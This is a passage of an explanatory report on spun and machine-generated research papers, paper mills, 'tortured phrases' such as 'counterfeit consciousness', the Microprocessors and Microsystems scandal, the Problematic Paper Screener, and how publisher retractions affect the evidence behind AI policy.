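# Machine-Paraphrased Research Papers and the Evidence Behind AI Policy

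## How altered text enters the research record and who relies on it

Machine paraphrase, or spinning, is the automatic rewording of existing text, usually by software that swaps words for synonyms. In research, its main use is to get copied work past plagiarism detectors, which look for matching strings of words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Since late 2022, they have made it easy to go beyond rewording and generate new passages, whole papers and references to works that do not exist. Some of this text now appears in scientific journals.

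Doctors who review a treatment and officials who draft a law both depend on an evidence base, the body of studies, reports and data behind the decision. An evidence base is contaminated when it includes items that look like research but lack the work or checking that would justify relying on them. An item can contaminate it without containing any false sentences. If somebody republishes a sound paper disguised as a new one, a reviewer who finds both versions will count one experiment twice.

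### From manuscript to retraction

A researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, where an editor rejects it or sends it to peer reviewers, typically two or three unpaid specialists in the same field. Reviewers comment on the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiment or audit the raw data, so they are better able to catch a bad argument than an invented result. If the editor accepts the paper, usually after revisions, the publisher edits and posts it. Elsevier and Clarivate then index the paper in their databases, Scopus and Web of Science, if they have approved the journal. Indexing lists the paper for searching and citation counts.

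Many researchers also post a preprint, a version put online before or without peer review. In *Statement of Carl Maxwell* (2026), testimony to Congress for the Association of American Publishers, Maxwell warned that journalists and other non-specialists can assume a preprint is as authoritative as a journal article. The publishers he represents have a commercial interest in journals, but the warning is fair.

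*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes several ways publishers deal with a faulty paper. A correction fixes a minor error and leaves the paper standing. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, which normally stays online, marked as retracted. Removal takes the paper off the publisher's site. Authors can also withdraw a manuscript before publication, so it never enters the record.

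Retraction is rare and slow. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined more than 107 million papers and found that publishers had retracted about 0.12% of those from 2021. The median delay before retraction over the last decade was about two years. The retraction rate has been doubling every 5.6 years. Computer science, which includes much AI research, has about 4.5 times the overall rate, though incomplete indexing of its conference papers may inflate that figure.

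Oppenlaender's retraction rates also vary widely by publisher, from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. A low rate can mean that a publisher has sound papers or that it does not look very hard for problems. Hindawi's rate is so high largely because Wiley, which had bought the company, retracted about 11,000 of its papers around 2023, according to Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Maxwell attributed the overall rise in retractions mostly to better detection. Retraction Watch, testifying at the same hearing, also called the rise a sign of progress, but added that retractions still take too long and happen too seldom.

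A retraction does not always mean that the results were wrong, because a paper can also be retracted for how it was produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines most large publishers follow, now lists paper mill use, fake reviewers, unverifiable authorship and undisclosed AI involvement among the grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE's chair acknowledged that batch retractions sometimes affect authors who had no part in the fraud.

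The lack of a retraction is even weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, collected 2,213 papers that share images with one another. The shared images imply that the studies did not happen as described, but publishers had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

### Why researchers buy papers

Academic employers count papers when they hire and promote. Some give credit only for papers in indexed journals, and some institutions and even countries pay authors who publish in prestigious journals. Kate Travis of Retraction Watch told the congressional hearing that this "publish or perish" culture had let paper mills flourish. In one survey that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write for them,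 or writing for others.

A paper mill is a business that sells fake or worthless research papers and authorships. Typically it prepares a manuscript, sells the places in the author list one by one, and gets the paper into a journal. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 adverts that seven paper mills had posted on the messaging app Telegram or their own websites. The median price was 788 US dollars for the first author's place and 420 for the fifth. About 64% of the adverts mention Scopus, as one would expect if buyers need papers that their employers will count. These figures are rough because one Russian business posted more than two thirds of the adverts, and the researchers chose sellers whose listings were easy to process.

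Some of the papers that paper mills advertise are later published. Journalists at *Nature* checked more than 600 of the adverts, linked to around 400 articles, and found 53 published papers with matching titles, five of which publishers had retracted, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*. The true number is probably higher, since mills are known to change a paper's wording between advert and publication.

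Paper mills that sell guaranteed publication need a way past journal editors, and sometimes an editor helps them. In a 2025 study, Richardson and colleagues examined *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written articles that the journal later retracted.

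Other sellers place papers in a changing set of cooperative journals. One firm, the Academic Research and Development Association, offered guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and in 86 by March 2024. Elsevier eventually removed a third of the indexed journals on the firm's 2020 list from its Scopus database, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals overall. In May 2021, the firm replaced a group of the removed journals on its site with new ones.

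The number of suspected paper mill articles has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubles every 15. The first figure counts only articles that someone has caught, and people have been looking harder, so part of the growth may come from increased detection. Even so, paper mills sell in volume and need cheap text, and rewording a published paper costs far less than doing a study.

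### Five cases that are easy to confuse

**Spun text.** At a House hearing in 2022, Congressman Bill Foster announced that he had written a groundbreaking physics paper, which was actually Enrico Fermi's 1939 paper on neutrons and uranium, reworded by a free online tool that disguises plagiarism. The rewording took 15 seconds (Kuo, 2022, *House Science Committee Investigates Scientific Publishing*). Rewording Fermi's findings does not make them false, but the claim that Foster ran the experiments is false. The results in a spun paper may therefore be true, but readers have no reason to think that the named authors did any work or could answer a question about it. Rewording can also destroy the meaning. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) gives the example of "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". Researchers call such mangled terms tortured phrases and use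 them to find spun papers.

**LLM-edited text.** An author who writes English with difficulty may finish a study and ask a chatbot to smooth the prose. The data and conclusions are still the author's, and the editing doesn't affect whether they are right unless the chatbot alters a claim and nobody notices. If the author has done the work and checked the result, this is not contamination. Besançon points out that many in his field long used the writing aid Grammarly for the same purpose without having to disclose it. He is concerned that an outsider can hardly tell a paper that an LLM polished from one that it wrote. Any count of LLM-assisted text, meaning text that an LLM wrote, translated or edited to any degree, includes both without distinguishing them.

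The clearest examples of wholly generated papers are older than chatbots. Around 2005, students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a spoof program that uses a random grammar to produce meaningless papers (Labbé, Labbé and Portet, *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*). In 2014 the publishers IEEE and Springer withdrew more than 120 of these papers, but a later search, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 at 19 publishers, 197 of them still available without any warning.

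Chatbots write readable paragraphs, so their use is now usually revealed by careless mistakes. Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, reported more than 70 papers with leftovers such as "Regenerate Response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. These leftovers are good evidence that somebody pasted in chatbot output without reading it, but weaker evidence that the experiments never took place. If a program wrote the entire paper and there was no study, no data support the reported results, and any that turn out to be true are true by luck or because the model repeated something already well known.

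**A hallucinated reference** is a citation, usually from an LLM, to a work that does not exist. The model generates a plausible author, title and journal the same way it generates any other text. At first, the damage is limited to the sentence that cited the missing work, which loses its support but may still be true. The paper's own data may be perfectly good. One publisher evidently took that view of papers with fake references by a sports journal's editor-in-chief and decided to correct them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. Still, an author who cites a work without opening it gives readers a reason to check the rest.

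**A well-written paper can contain invented data** even if its references are real and a human wrote all of it. The nearest example in AI research is "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a November 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student, which reported that AI leads to more scientific discoveries. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor came to doubt it and alerted the university. After a confidential review, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

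MIT did not call the data fabricated, and it cited privacy law as its reason for not disclosing the outcome of the review. Either way, the paper does not support its conclusion, whatever AI's real effect on discovery may be. A search for odd wording would have missed this preprint and might well flag an honest paper that a chatbot had polished.

### Who relies on the record

Developers who train models on scientific papers are one group exposed to altered text. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, notes that the text used to train GPT-J, an early open model, included scientific papers. Retracting a paper does not change a model that has already learned from it. In remarks that The Debrief published in 2025, Reese Richardson worried that nobody knows which fraudulent papers will go into future models, which people will then use to write more papers. He had not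 measured this effect.

Literature reviewers are exposed more directly. A systematic review finds, assesses and combines all the research on a question by a stated method, so a bad study that meets the entry criteria is averaged in with the good ones. Software now does part of this work, and some of it uses retrieval, which means it fetches documents as it answers. Retraction Watch has reported that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, has started checking its reviews for retracted studies and has found scores of them. That check only finds retracted papers, so it would miss the two thirds of the image-sharing papers that have not been retracted.

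Then there are the officials who write AI policy. McCormick, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Rich McCormick*, told the 2026 hearing that a policymaker who acts on published evidence is acting on trust, and Oppenlaender points to studies that found retracted research in policy documents. In AI governance, "evidence" covers a wide range of material:

- Capability tests measure what a model can do on set tasks.
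- Incident data record failures and harms from systems in use.
- Economic studies estimate effects on jobs, wages and productivity.
- Legal and social research examines how existing law applies and how people are affected.
- Position papers argue for what a company, trade body or campaign group wants.

Much of this is never peer reviewed by a journal. Position papers need particular care because they are good evidence of what an organisation wants, but on everything else they are only as reliable as their sources. Maxwell's testimony is an example. He asked Congress to encourage the use of licensed, verified journal articles as inputs for high-stakes AI systems, and the members he represents sell those licences.

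The MIT preprint entered policy documents as an economic study. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that both the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs members of the US Congress, referred to it. The first version of the CRS report *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, dated 27 March 2025, summarised three studies. On 16 May, the day of MIT's announcement, CRS issued an update with two. Judging from the dates and Stanford's list, the dropped study was almost certainly the MIT preprint. MIT had carried out its review in early February, but the review was confidential, so the analysts who wrote the March briefing had no public warning.

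## Microprocessors and Microsystems: the journal where tortured phrases were studied

Three computer scientists in France and Russia kept finding bizarre vocabulary in recent computer science papers. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named the phenomenon and traced the largest cluster of such phrases to *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal founded in 1976 that covers computer hardware and software. Scopus also lists the journal under artificial intelligence.

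### From "random forest" to "irregular timberland"

In machine learning, a random forest is a method that trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their votes into one answer. A spinner replaces the term word by word, without accounting for that meaning. It can change "random" to "arbitrary" or "irregular", and "forest" to "timberland", "backwoods" or even "lush territory". One of the journal's papers, on predicting sports injuries, used the phrase "irregular timberland". Each substitution looks reasonable by itself, but the method has nothing to do with woodland, so the new phrase doesn't refer to anything.

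The damage is worse when a word has several meanings and the spinner picks a synonym for the wrong one. A computer network becomes an "organization". An amino acid becomes an amino "corrosive", an example Cabanac gives in The Transmitter's *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*. Spinners also garble abbreviations. In *A rule-based structure of three pigs*, Smut Clyde (2022), a pseudonymous blogger who investigates research fraud, traced the pigs in the title to HOG, short for "histogram of gradients", a way of describing the shapes in an image.

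Many of the phrases in the 2021 study stand for basic concepts in AI and computing:

| Phrase in published papers | Established term | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence | the field itself |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network | the many-layered model behind most current AI |
| innocent Bayes | naïve Bayes | a simple classifier that treats each clue as independent |
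| mean square blunder | mean square error | a measure of how far predictions fall from the true values |
| designs preparing unit | graphics processing unit | the type of chip that does most AI training |
| subterranean insect province | ant colony | an optimisation method modelled on how ants find paths |

To find out where such phrases came from, Cabanac and colleagues typed the correct terms into Spinbot, a website that rewrites up to 10,000 characters for free, and got the tortured versions back. Spinbot's owners do not disclose how it works, but word-by-word substitution is a safe inference from its output. The output also varies between runs, with "artificial intelligence" becoming "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" and "computerized reasoning" on different attempts. Two people who spin the same source will therefore get different texts, which are hard to match with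 each other as well as with the original.

Plagiarism checkers look for matching strings of words, and few of these survive if a spinner changes every third or fourth word. One paper in the journal, on logistics, copied the abstract of a study that sorted Turkish tweets by industry. The original gave accuracy rates for banking, football, telecoms and retail. The copy gave an "exactness rate" for "the financial area", "soccer", "correspondence" and retail, with every percentage unchanged to two decimal places, so the copying is clear to anyone who compares the two. The same paper expanded CNN, which meant "convolutional neural network" in its source, as "Cable News Network".

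A specialist would not write this way because technical terms work as names. Researchers learn them from the papers they read and use them to search for more. An author who cites a paper on random forests has the correct term in front of them, as Cabanac and colleagues point out, and has no reason to invent another. Weak English, the obvious innocent explanation, more often shows in the grammar around a term than in the term itself. Cabanac told The Transmitter that a single awkward phrase might be a coincidence or a sign of trouble with English, but the autism paper had 25.

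In a statement included in Retraction Watch's *‘Tortured phrases’, lost in translation* (2021), Elsevier blamed the phrases on "reverse translation software", which turns English into another language and back. That could also mangle terms, but the Spinbot test reproduced the actual phrases, so synonym-swapping better explains most of them. LLMs are a poor explanation, because a model that predicts the usual next word will tend to write "random forest". When Sage retracted a paper in October 2023, its notice linked the paper's tortured phrases to an LLM. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce them with Spinbot but not with GPT models, and Sage corrected the notice in January 2024, according to AcademicJobs' *Retraction Correction Reveals Tortured Phrases in Scientific Writing Predate AI Language Models*.

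### Thirty phrases and 1,078 papers

Cabanac and colleagues found their first tortured phrases by chance. They then collected more from the same papers, since a machine-paraphrased paper rarely has just one. On 25 May 2021 they searched for 30 phrases in Dimensions, an index that covers more of the literature than Scopus or Web of Science and searches the full text of papers. The search found 860 articles with at least one of the phrases, according to *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles*, a report in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most of any journal, with 31.

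Thirty-one papers is under 4% of the total, and the ranking is only a rough guide. The phrases came from computing, so a computing journal was always likely to rank near the top. A few of the phrases, such as "enormous information", can also occur in honest writing. The researchers still used the ranking to decide where to look, and they downloaded every full-length article in the journal's volumes from February 2018 to June 2021. Dropping two with missing dates left 1,078.

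For each article, they extracted the dates on which the journal received, revised and accepted it. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 108 days in the early 2020 volumes to 25 days in the early 2021 volumes, while the number of articles rose from 174 to 499. Those 25 days had to cover finding reviewers, waiting for their reports, any revision and a final decision. Some papers are accepted quickly for good reasons, and the journal had accepted one in 19 days before 2021, but it is hard to see how it could properly review nearly three times as many papers in a quarter of the time.

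Of the 404 papers that the journal accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors at institutions in mainland China, compared with 58 of the 615 that took more than 40 days. The researchers concluded that the journal had handled the two groups differently. The authors' country is not evidence against any of them, and the same imbalance would appear if one supplier had submitted most of the quickly accepted papers for Chinese customers. Smut Clyde thinks that is what happened, and notes that the authors included lecturers in architecture, business administration and physical education.

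The dates also came in clusters. Cabanac and colleagues defined a block as a set of papers whose submission, revision and acceptance dates all matched to within a day. They found 111 blocks of ten or more papers, some of them overlapping, and 40 of 20 or more. One block held 30 papers that were submitted on 22 or 23 November 2020, revised on 9 or 10 December and accepted on 14 or 15 December. Four were ordinary papers, and the rest belonged to three special issues, which are themed collections usually handled by guest editors. Thirty papers handled by separate editors and reviewers would be unlikely to share all three dates. The researchers could find no explanation within a normal editorial process.

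Catriona Fennell, Elsevier's director of journal services, later wrote in a comment under the Retraction Watch article that the suspicious ordinary papers had started out in special issues. Guest editors had accepted them without the editor-in-chief's approval, and the journal had then moved them to regular issues at the authors' request. This explains why the blocks included ordinary papers, but not why the dates matched.

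### What the detector could and could not establish

In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues suspected that language models had produced or translated some of the text. They tested this with the GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI had released to recognise text from its 2019 model, GPT-2. The detector estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a machine wrote a passage. OpenAI reported about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version of GPT-2, but gave no separate rates for false alarms and misses.

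The researchers ran the detector on the abstracts of 389 papers from the early 2021 volumes that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. They also ran it on five control sets:

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, early 2021, acceptance in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Same journal, earlier volumes, acceptance after 41 days or more | 50 | 16% |
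| Applied mathematics journals with careful editing, similar topics | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, put into Chinese and back by Google Translate | 50 | 20% |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal on wireless technology, put into English by Google Translate | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier articles from 2021, all fields | 139,236 | 3% |

The quick papers clearly differ from Elsevier's general output, but the translated sets are the more important comparison. Many researchers write in their own language and then use a translation program, which is legitimate. Cabanac and colleagues had already found that the detector marked English translations of some French texts as fake. Without the translated controls, high scores in a journal with many Chinese authors might have meant only that they used Google Translate. The closest comparison is the Chinese wireless journal, where 36% of abstracts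 scored 0.9 or more, less than half the share among the quick papers. Ordinary translation therefore does not seem to fully explain the result.

Fifty abstracts is a small sample, so the researchers calculated how far off each percentage could be. They used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For a sample of N scores, the chance that the observed share below any cut-off is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). They allowed each of the six sets a 1 in 120 chance of error, or 5% in all, and solved for ε. The margin is about 8.4 percentage points for the 389 quick papers, 23.4 for a set of 50 and 0.4 for the big Elsevier set. At a cut-off of 0.9, the figure for the quick papers could be as low as 72.6% and the figure for the Chinese wireless abstracts as high as 59.4%, so a gap remains. At the lowest cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.2, the two ranges overlap, so the comparison is undecided.

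The calculation assumes that the scores in each set are independent. This is doubtful for the quick papers, because papers from one supplier using the same tools would tend to score alike. If they did come from one supplier, the 389 papers carry less information than 389 independently written ones would, and the true margin of error is wider. The gap is large enough that the conclusion about the group probably holds anyway.

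These scores aren't reliable enough to judge a single paper. More than a third of the translated Chinese abstracts scored 0.9 or more, though there was no reason to doubt those papers. The detector also misses bad text. In a paper on simulating football, one garbled passage scored 99.98% and another, about "dark coherent regulators", scored 1.5%. And since both translated text and GPT-2 text can score high, a high score doesn't show which tool the author used. Cabanac and colleagues acknowledged that a paper with a high score might be scientifically sound, and put more weight on how high scores clustered. In the Elsevier set, 72.1% of the journal's articles scored 0.7 or more. Among the other journals with at least 25 such articles, the highest share was 13.6%.

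They were less careful in a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, they wrote that "hundreds of suspect papers appeared in dozens of reputable journals". For most of those journals the detector score was the only evidence, and a few per cent of papers scoring high is about what one would expect if some authors had used translation software.

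### A water-leak detector and a list of missing references

The researchers also read some of the papers closely and reported on eight. One of them, from April 2021, is about nursing patients who have had a heart valve replaced and monitoring their medical images in real time. It includes a circuit diagram and a description of an "Image Detection Sensor". Both come from an electronics website's article on a battery-powered alarm for water leaks. In the original, two bare copper wires wrapped in a sponge act as a probe, and the circuit responds when water lowers the resistance between them. The heart valve paper still mentions the sponge, the wires and the leak in what is supposed to be a description of medical imaging.

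The copy also changes the engineering. In the original, a leak brings the probe's resistance down to less than a few hundred kilohms. In the spun version, the value is "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms", which no one could build from. Another figure in the paper, an MRI scan of artificial heart valves, is identical to one in a 2015 medical article and appears without credit. If a monitoring system ever existed, a reader cannot tell from the paper what it was. Because of its title, the paper could still turn up in a search for evidence on nursing after heart surgery.

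The other example, "Blockchain financial development based on FPGA and Convolutional Neural Network", concerns AI more directly and went online in November 2020. (An FPGA is a chip that users can rewire for a particular task.) The paper calls artificial intelligence "human-made consciousness" and neural networks "fake" or "counterfeit" neural organizations. The researchers could not match several entries in its reference list to any work, and their links are broken or lead to unrelated publications. The text credits one source to "Kiyoshi Erwang", but the reference list credits it to "T.D. Chaudhry, Gauche".

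Some of these references were probably real before they were paraphrased. One lists its authors as "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", which a spinner might produce from a paper by somebody called Song. It also cites "The executives, Inf. Framework", plausibly a garbled version of "Management Information Systems", which is part of a real journal's name. If so, these references differ from those that chatbots have since hallucinated, which had no original, but a reader trying to check a claim faces the same problem with both.

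The researchers suspected that a paper mill had supplied many of the papers. The questionable ones tended to have the same sequence of section headings, use the same five chart colours and include many block diagrams. These similarities suggest a common source, but nobody has published evidence of a sale. As of 17 June 2021, no one had commented on any of the 1,078 papers on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research.

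Cabanac and colleagues put the number of questionable articles at around 500. They added the 389 quickly handled papers to others from a queue of 225 that the journal had accepted but not yet assigned to a volume. The figure is therefore mostly a count of papers that the journal handled too fast, and it probably includes some by honest authors. Smut Clyde guessed that 600 of roughly 1,000 papers from 2020 and 2021 were fake.

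### What Elsevier did

Elsevier was already investigating when the preprint came out. The editor-in-chief had raised concerns in the spring of 2021 about some special-issue papers, a spokesman said in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier says integrity and rigor of peer review for 400 papers fell* (2021). In July the journal published expressions of concern, notices that warn readers while an investigation continues, for six special issues containing up to 400 articles. Elsevier said it would reassess each paper. On 21 July it acknowledged that the analysis by Cabanac and colleagues pointed to extensive disguised plagiarism.

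The publisher blamed a "configuration error" during a move to a new editorial system, which sent papers accepted by guest editors to publication without the editor-in-chief's approval. The error explains why the last check failed, but not why the guest editors accepted such papers or why nobody at the journal noticed output nearly tripling. Elsevier promised that an editor-in-chief or board member would confirm every future acceptance in a special issue. The company has continued to have problems with special issues. In 2026 it retracted 120 papers from another journal over manipulated peer review in guest-edited special issues, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*.

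At *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, Elsevier at first labelled the papers it removed "withdrawn", a term it normally uses for articles not yet in a numbered issue. The notices said that much of the special issue included "unoriginal and heavily paraphrased content". Pesquisa FAPESP counted 165 articles that the publisher had retracted or removed by 2022. In May 2022 Smut Clyde complained that the withdrawals had stopped partway, leaving most of the suspect papers in place under a general warning.

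Elsevier then began to retract articles in bulk. The journal published a *Retraction notice to the articles published in the Special issue Signal Processing* (2023), then another *Retraction notice to the articles published in the Special Issue Signal Processing* (2024) and a *Retraction notice to the articles published in the Special issue Smart Agri* (2024). The total is therefore almost certainly well above 165. Some of these retractions came about three years after publication, compared with a median of two years across the literature.

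In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed 77 of the 150 papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems, Volume 81* (March 2021) as withdrawn. These included the football simulation paper, but not two others that Cabanac and colleagues had singled out. One, on pancreatitis in infants, uses a diagram from a Spanish thesis on video coding. The other, on infection after breast surgery, uses a heart rate monitor circuit from a hobby electronics website. The bulk notices may cover papers that dblp does not mark, so either could have been retracted since, but readers who find them through dblp will see no warning.

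## The Problematic Paper Screener: searching 130 million papers

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov look for tortured phrases in the rest of the literature with the Problematic Paper Screener, a free public website that Cabanac set up in February 2021. It searches about 130 million papers every week, according to a January 2025 article by Cabanac and his colleagues. The site also tracks how publishers respond. Its table *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, last updated on 21 September 2026, lists 409 flagged papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, of which Elsevier has retracted 388.

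### From a phrase to a flagged paper

The screener runs a list of search queries, called fingerprints, for wording that an honest author is unlikely to use. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes how this works for SCIgen, the spoof program that writes meaningless papers. SCIgen's grammar contains stock passages such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done", so a search for them finds its output. Spinners have no stock passages, but *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) points out that they tend to make the same substitutions repeatedly. A phrase from one spun paper is therefore a good way to find others.

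The screener sends its queries to Dimensions, the index that Cabanac and colleagues used for their 2021 search. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the query "A B C"~5 finds papers with all three words inside a window of five, which catches copies where the spinner has added an extra word. Other queries match "bosom" only if "breast" also appears in the paper, and "profound learning" only if "deep learning" does, presumably because a spinner seldom changes every instance of a term.

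A single match is weak evidence of a problem. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists how many papers each query finds. "Brain organization", a spun version of "neural network", finds 25,353, but neuroscientists use the phrase in its ordinary sense. "Cadence design" finds 10,541, probably because many engineers use chip-design software from Cadence Design Systems. "In the presence of N2" finds 5,077 and is a normal phrase in chemistry.

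The site therefore lists a paper only if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one that is obvious by itself, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". About 3% of the papers with at least one matching phrase meet this rule, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*.

People then have to decide whether a listed paper is problematic or genuine. They open it, compare its odd phrases with the expected terms, and report what they find on PubPeer. As of October 2021, users had judged 744 of 2,088 suspect papers problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344. The people who run the screener also read these reports for new odd phrases and add those that produce few false alarms to its search list.

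The site lists twelve publishers that use the screener or its fingerprints in some way, including Elsevier, IEEE, Springer Nature and Wiley. The evidence for some is weak (for Cambridge University Press it is a job advert). Anybody can download the fingerprints, so that publishers can check manuscripts before accepting them. A paper mill could also use them to clean up its manuscripts before submission.

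### How many papers it has found

| Date of count | Phrases on the list | Papers flagged | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 276 | 1,823 | no figure |
| October 2023 | about 4,000 | 11,945 | 644, when the total was just over 12,000 |
| Early 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 | about 2,900 |
| September 2026 | more than 8,000 | at least 26,346 | at least 9,327 |

The 2021 count of papers comes from Cabanac and the 2023 count from Martel and colleagues. *Year after year* (2023) gives the length of the list that year, and The Transmitter reported the 644 retractions. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for early 2025. The last row is the total for the 50 publishers with the highest retraction rates in the screener's table. The other 18 publishers have no recorded retractions and at most 36 flagged papers each,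 so including them would change little.

At the start of 2025, the screener had flagged 18,000 of 130 million papers, or about 1 in 7,200. With the September 2026 total, the rate is closer to 1 in 4,900, assuming the index is still about the same size. This increase is poor evidence that spinning is spreading, because the list of phrases is now about 29 times as long as it was in 2021, so the screener finds more old papers as well as new ones. The rules have also changed. In 2021, papers with at least three phrases entered the queue for human checking, whereas the automatic threshold is now five.

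Retractions have grown faster than the count of flagged papers. Publishers had retracted about 5% of the flagged papers when the total passed 12,000, 16% in early 2025 and 35% by September 2026. The true share is probably a little higher, because some publishers mark a paper as retracted on their own site but don't update its record at Crossref, the registry where the screener gets its data.

### Why the count is a floor

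A query can only find a phrase that somebody has already noticed. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) gives an idea of how many papers this misses. The auditors found tortured phrases in two of the 101 papers they sampled, or 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7%). When they used the screener on the 7,375 papers from their initial search, they found only nine more, for a total of eleven, or 0.15%. The 2% estimate rests on only two papers, but even the bottom of its confidence interval is above 0.15%.

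The screener also covers some subjects much better than others, because most people who contribute phrases work in science and engineering. The threshold of five excludes short papers and papers with only a few spun passages, unless a person has looked at them or one of the phrases is obvious. Some flagged papers are false alarms, which inflate the count, but they would have to be very common to outweigh the omissions.

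### Where the papers cluster

Hardly any journal has a rate close to the average of 1 in 4,900, since most have no flagged papers and a few have hundreds. The rate also varies by publication year. *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science*, a presentation in the library of the French school Enssib, put it at 3 in 10,000 for papers published in 2021, as of October 2023. Of these flagged papers, 68% had authors at Indian institutions and 9% at Chinese ones.

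The main cluster of flagged papers is in conference proceedings. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac counted 20,066 flagged papers from 2005 to 2024 and found that 37% were in proceedings. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes the papers of many computing conferences, published 82% of the proceedings papers. It now accounts for a third of all flagged papers in the screener's table.

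Swart and colleagues examined the worst conference, a January 2024 meeting in Ethiopia on optimisation, computing and wireless communication. It published 324 papers, all by authors in India or China. The screener flagged 260 of them, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each, so peer review can hardly have worked. Six of the 34 organisers and 31 of the 134 reviewers had written papers that drew complaints on PubPeer.

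By February 2025, IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 15 of the 260 papers. The September 2026 table lists 418 flagged papers from the conference, all of them retracted. Swart and colleagues counted only 324 papers in total, so the two counts must cover different sets of records.

Whether a flagged paper is retracted depends heavily on where it appeared. Springer Nature has retracted 194 of the 206 flagged papers in its journal *Multimedia Tools and Applications* and 128 of 136 in *Soft Computing*. In its book series *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*, which collects conference papers, it has retracted 8 of 724. The publisher has probably investigated its journals but not yet its books, since the papers in the books seem unlikely to be so much better.

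### IOP Publishing's retractions

IOP Publishing, owned by the UK's Institute of Physics, has twice retracted papers in bulk after the screener found tortured phrases, and it handled the retractions differently each time.

In February 2022 IOP retracted some 350 papers from two conference volumes. The screener had found tortured phrases in 20 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *The author of a retracted paper learns to be careful* (2022), and an anonymous whistleblower had also complained. IOP then investigated both volumes in full and found "systematic manipulation of the publication process", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). Nearly all the papers, for example, had more than one unrelated reference to the conference organisers. The other 330 or so papers had no known tortured phrases and may not have been spun, but they had come through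 the same corrupt process.

In a smaller, more recent batch, IOP retracted nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings, according to Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026), published on 9 October. One paper used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes. The article lists 29 papers from *Journal of Physics: Conference Series*, 8 from the earth and environmental science series and 43 from the materials science and engineering series, which add up to 80. Either the headline figure is rounded up or the breakdown omits some papers, so 80 is the safer figure until someone counts the retraction notices.

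The screener's own table doesn't settle the matter because it gives totals without dates. In September 2026, it listed 335 retractions among IOP's 438 flagged papers (76%). AIP Publishing, the American Institute of Physics' publisher, also puts out large numbers of conference papers, and it had retracted 12 of 980. So a missing retraction notice on a spun physics paper may only reflect which institute published it.

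In this batch, IOP appears to have acted on the papers the screener had flagged. This is quicker than investigating whole volumes and easier to defend to each author, because the evidence is in the text. But it removes only poorly disguised papers. If IOP had done the same in 2022, about 330 papers would have stayed in the literature.

### Searching without Dimensions, and without a list

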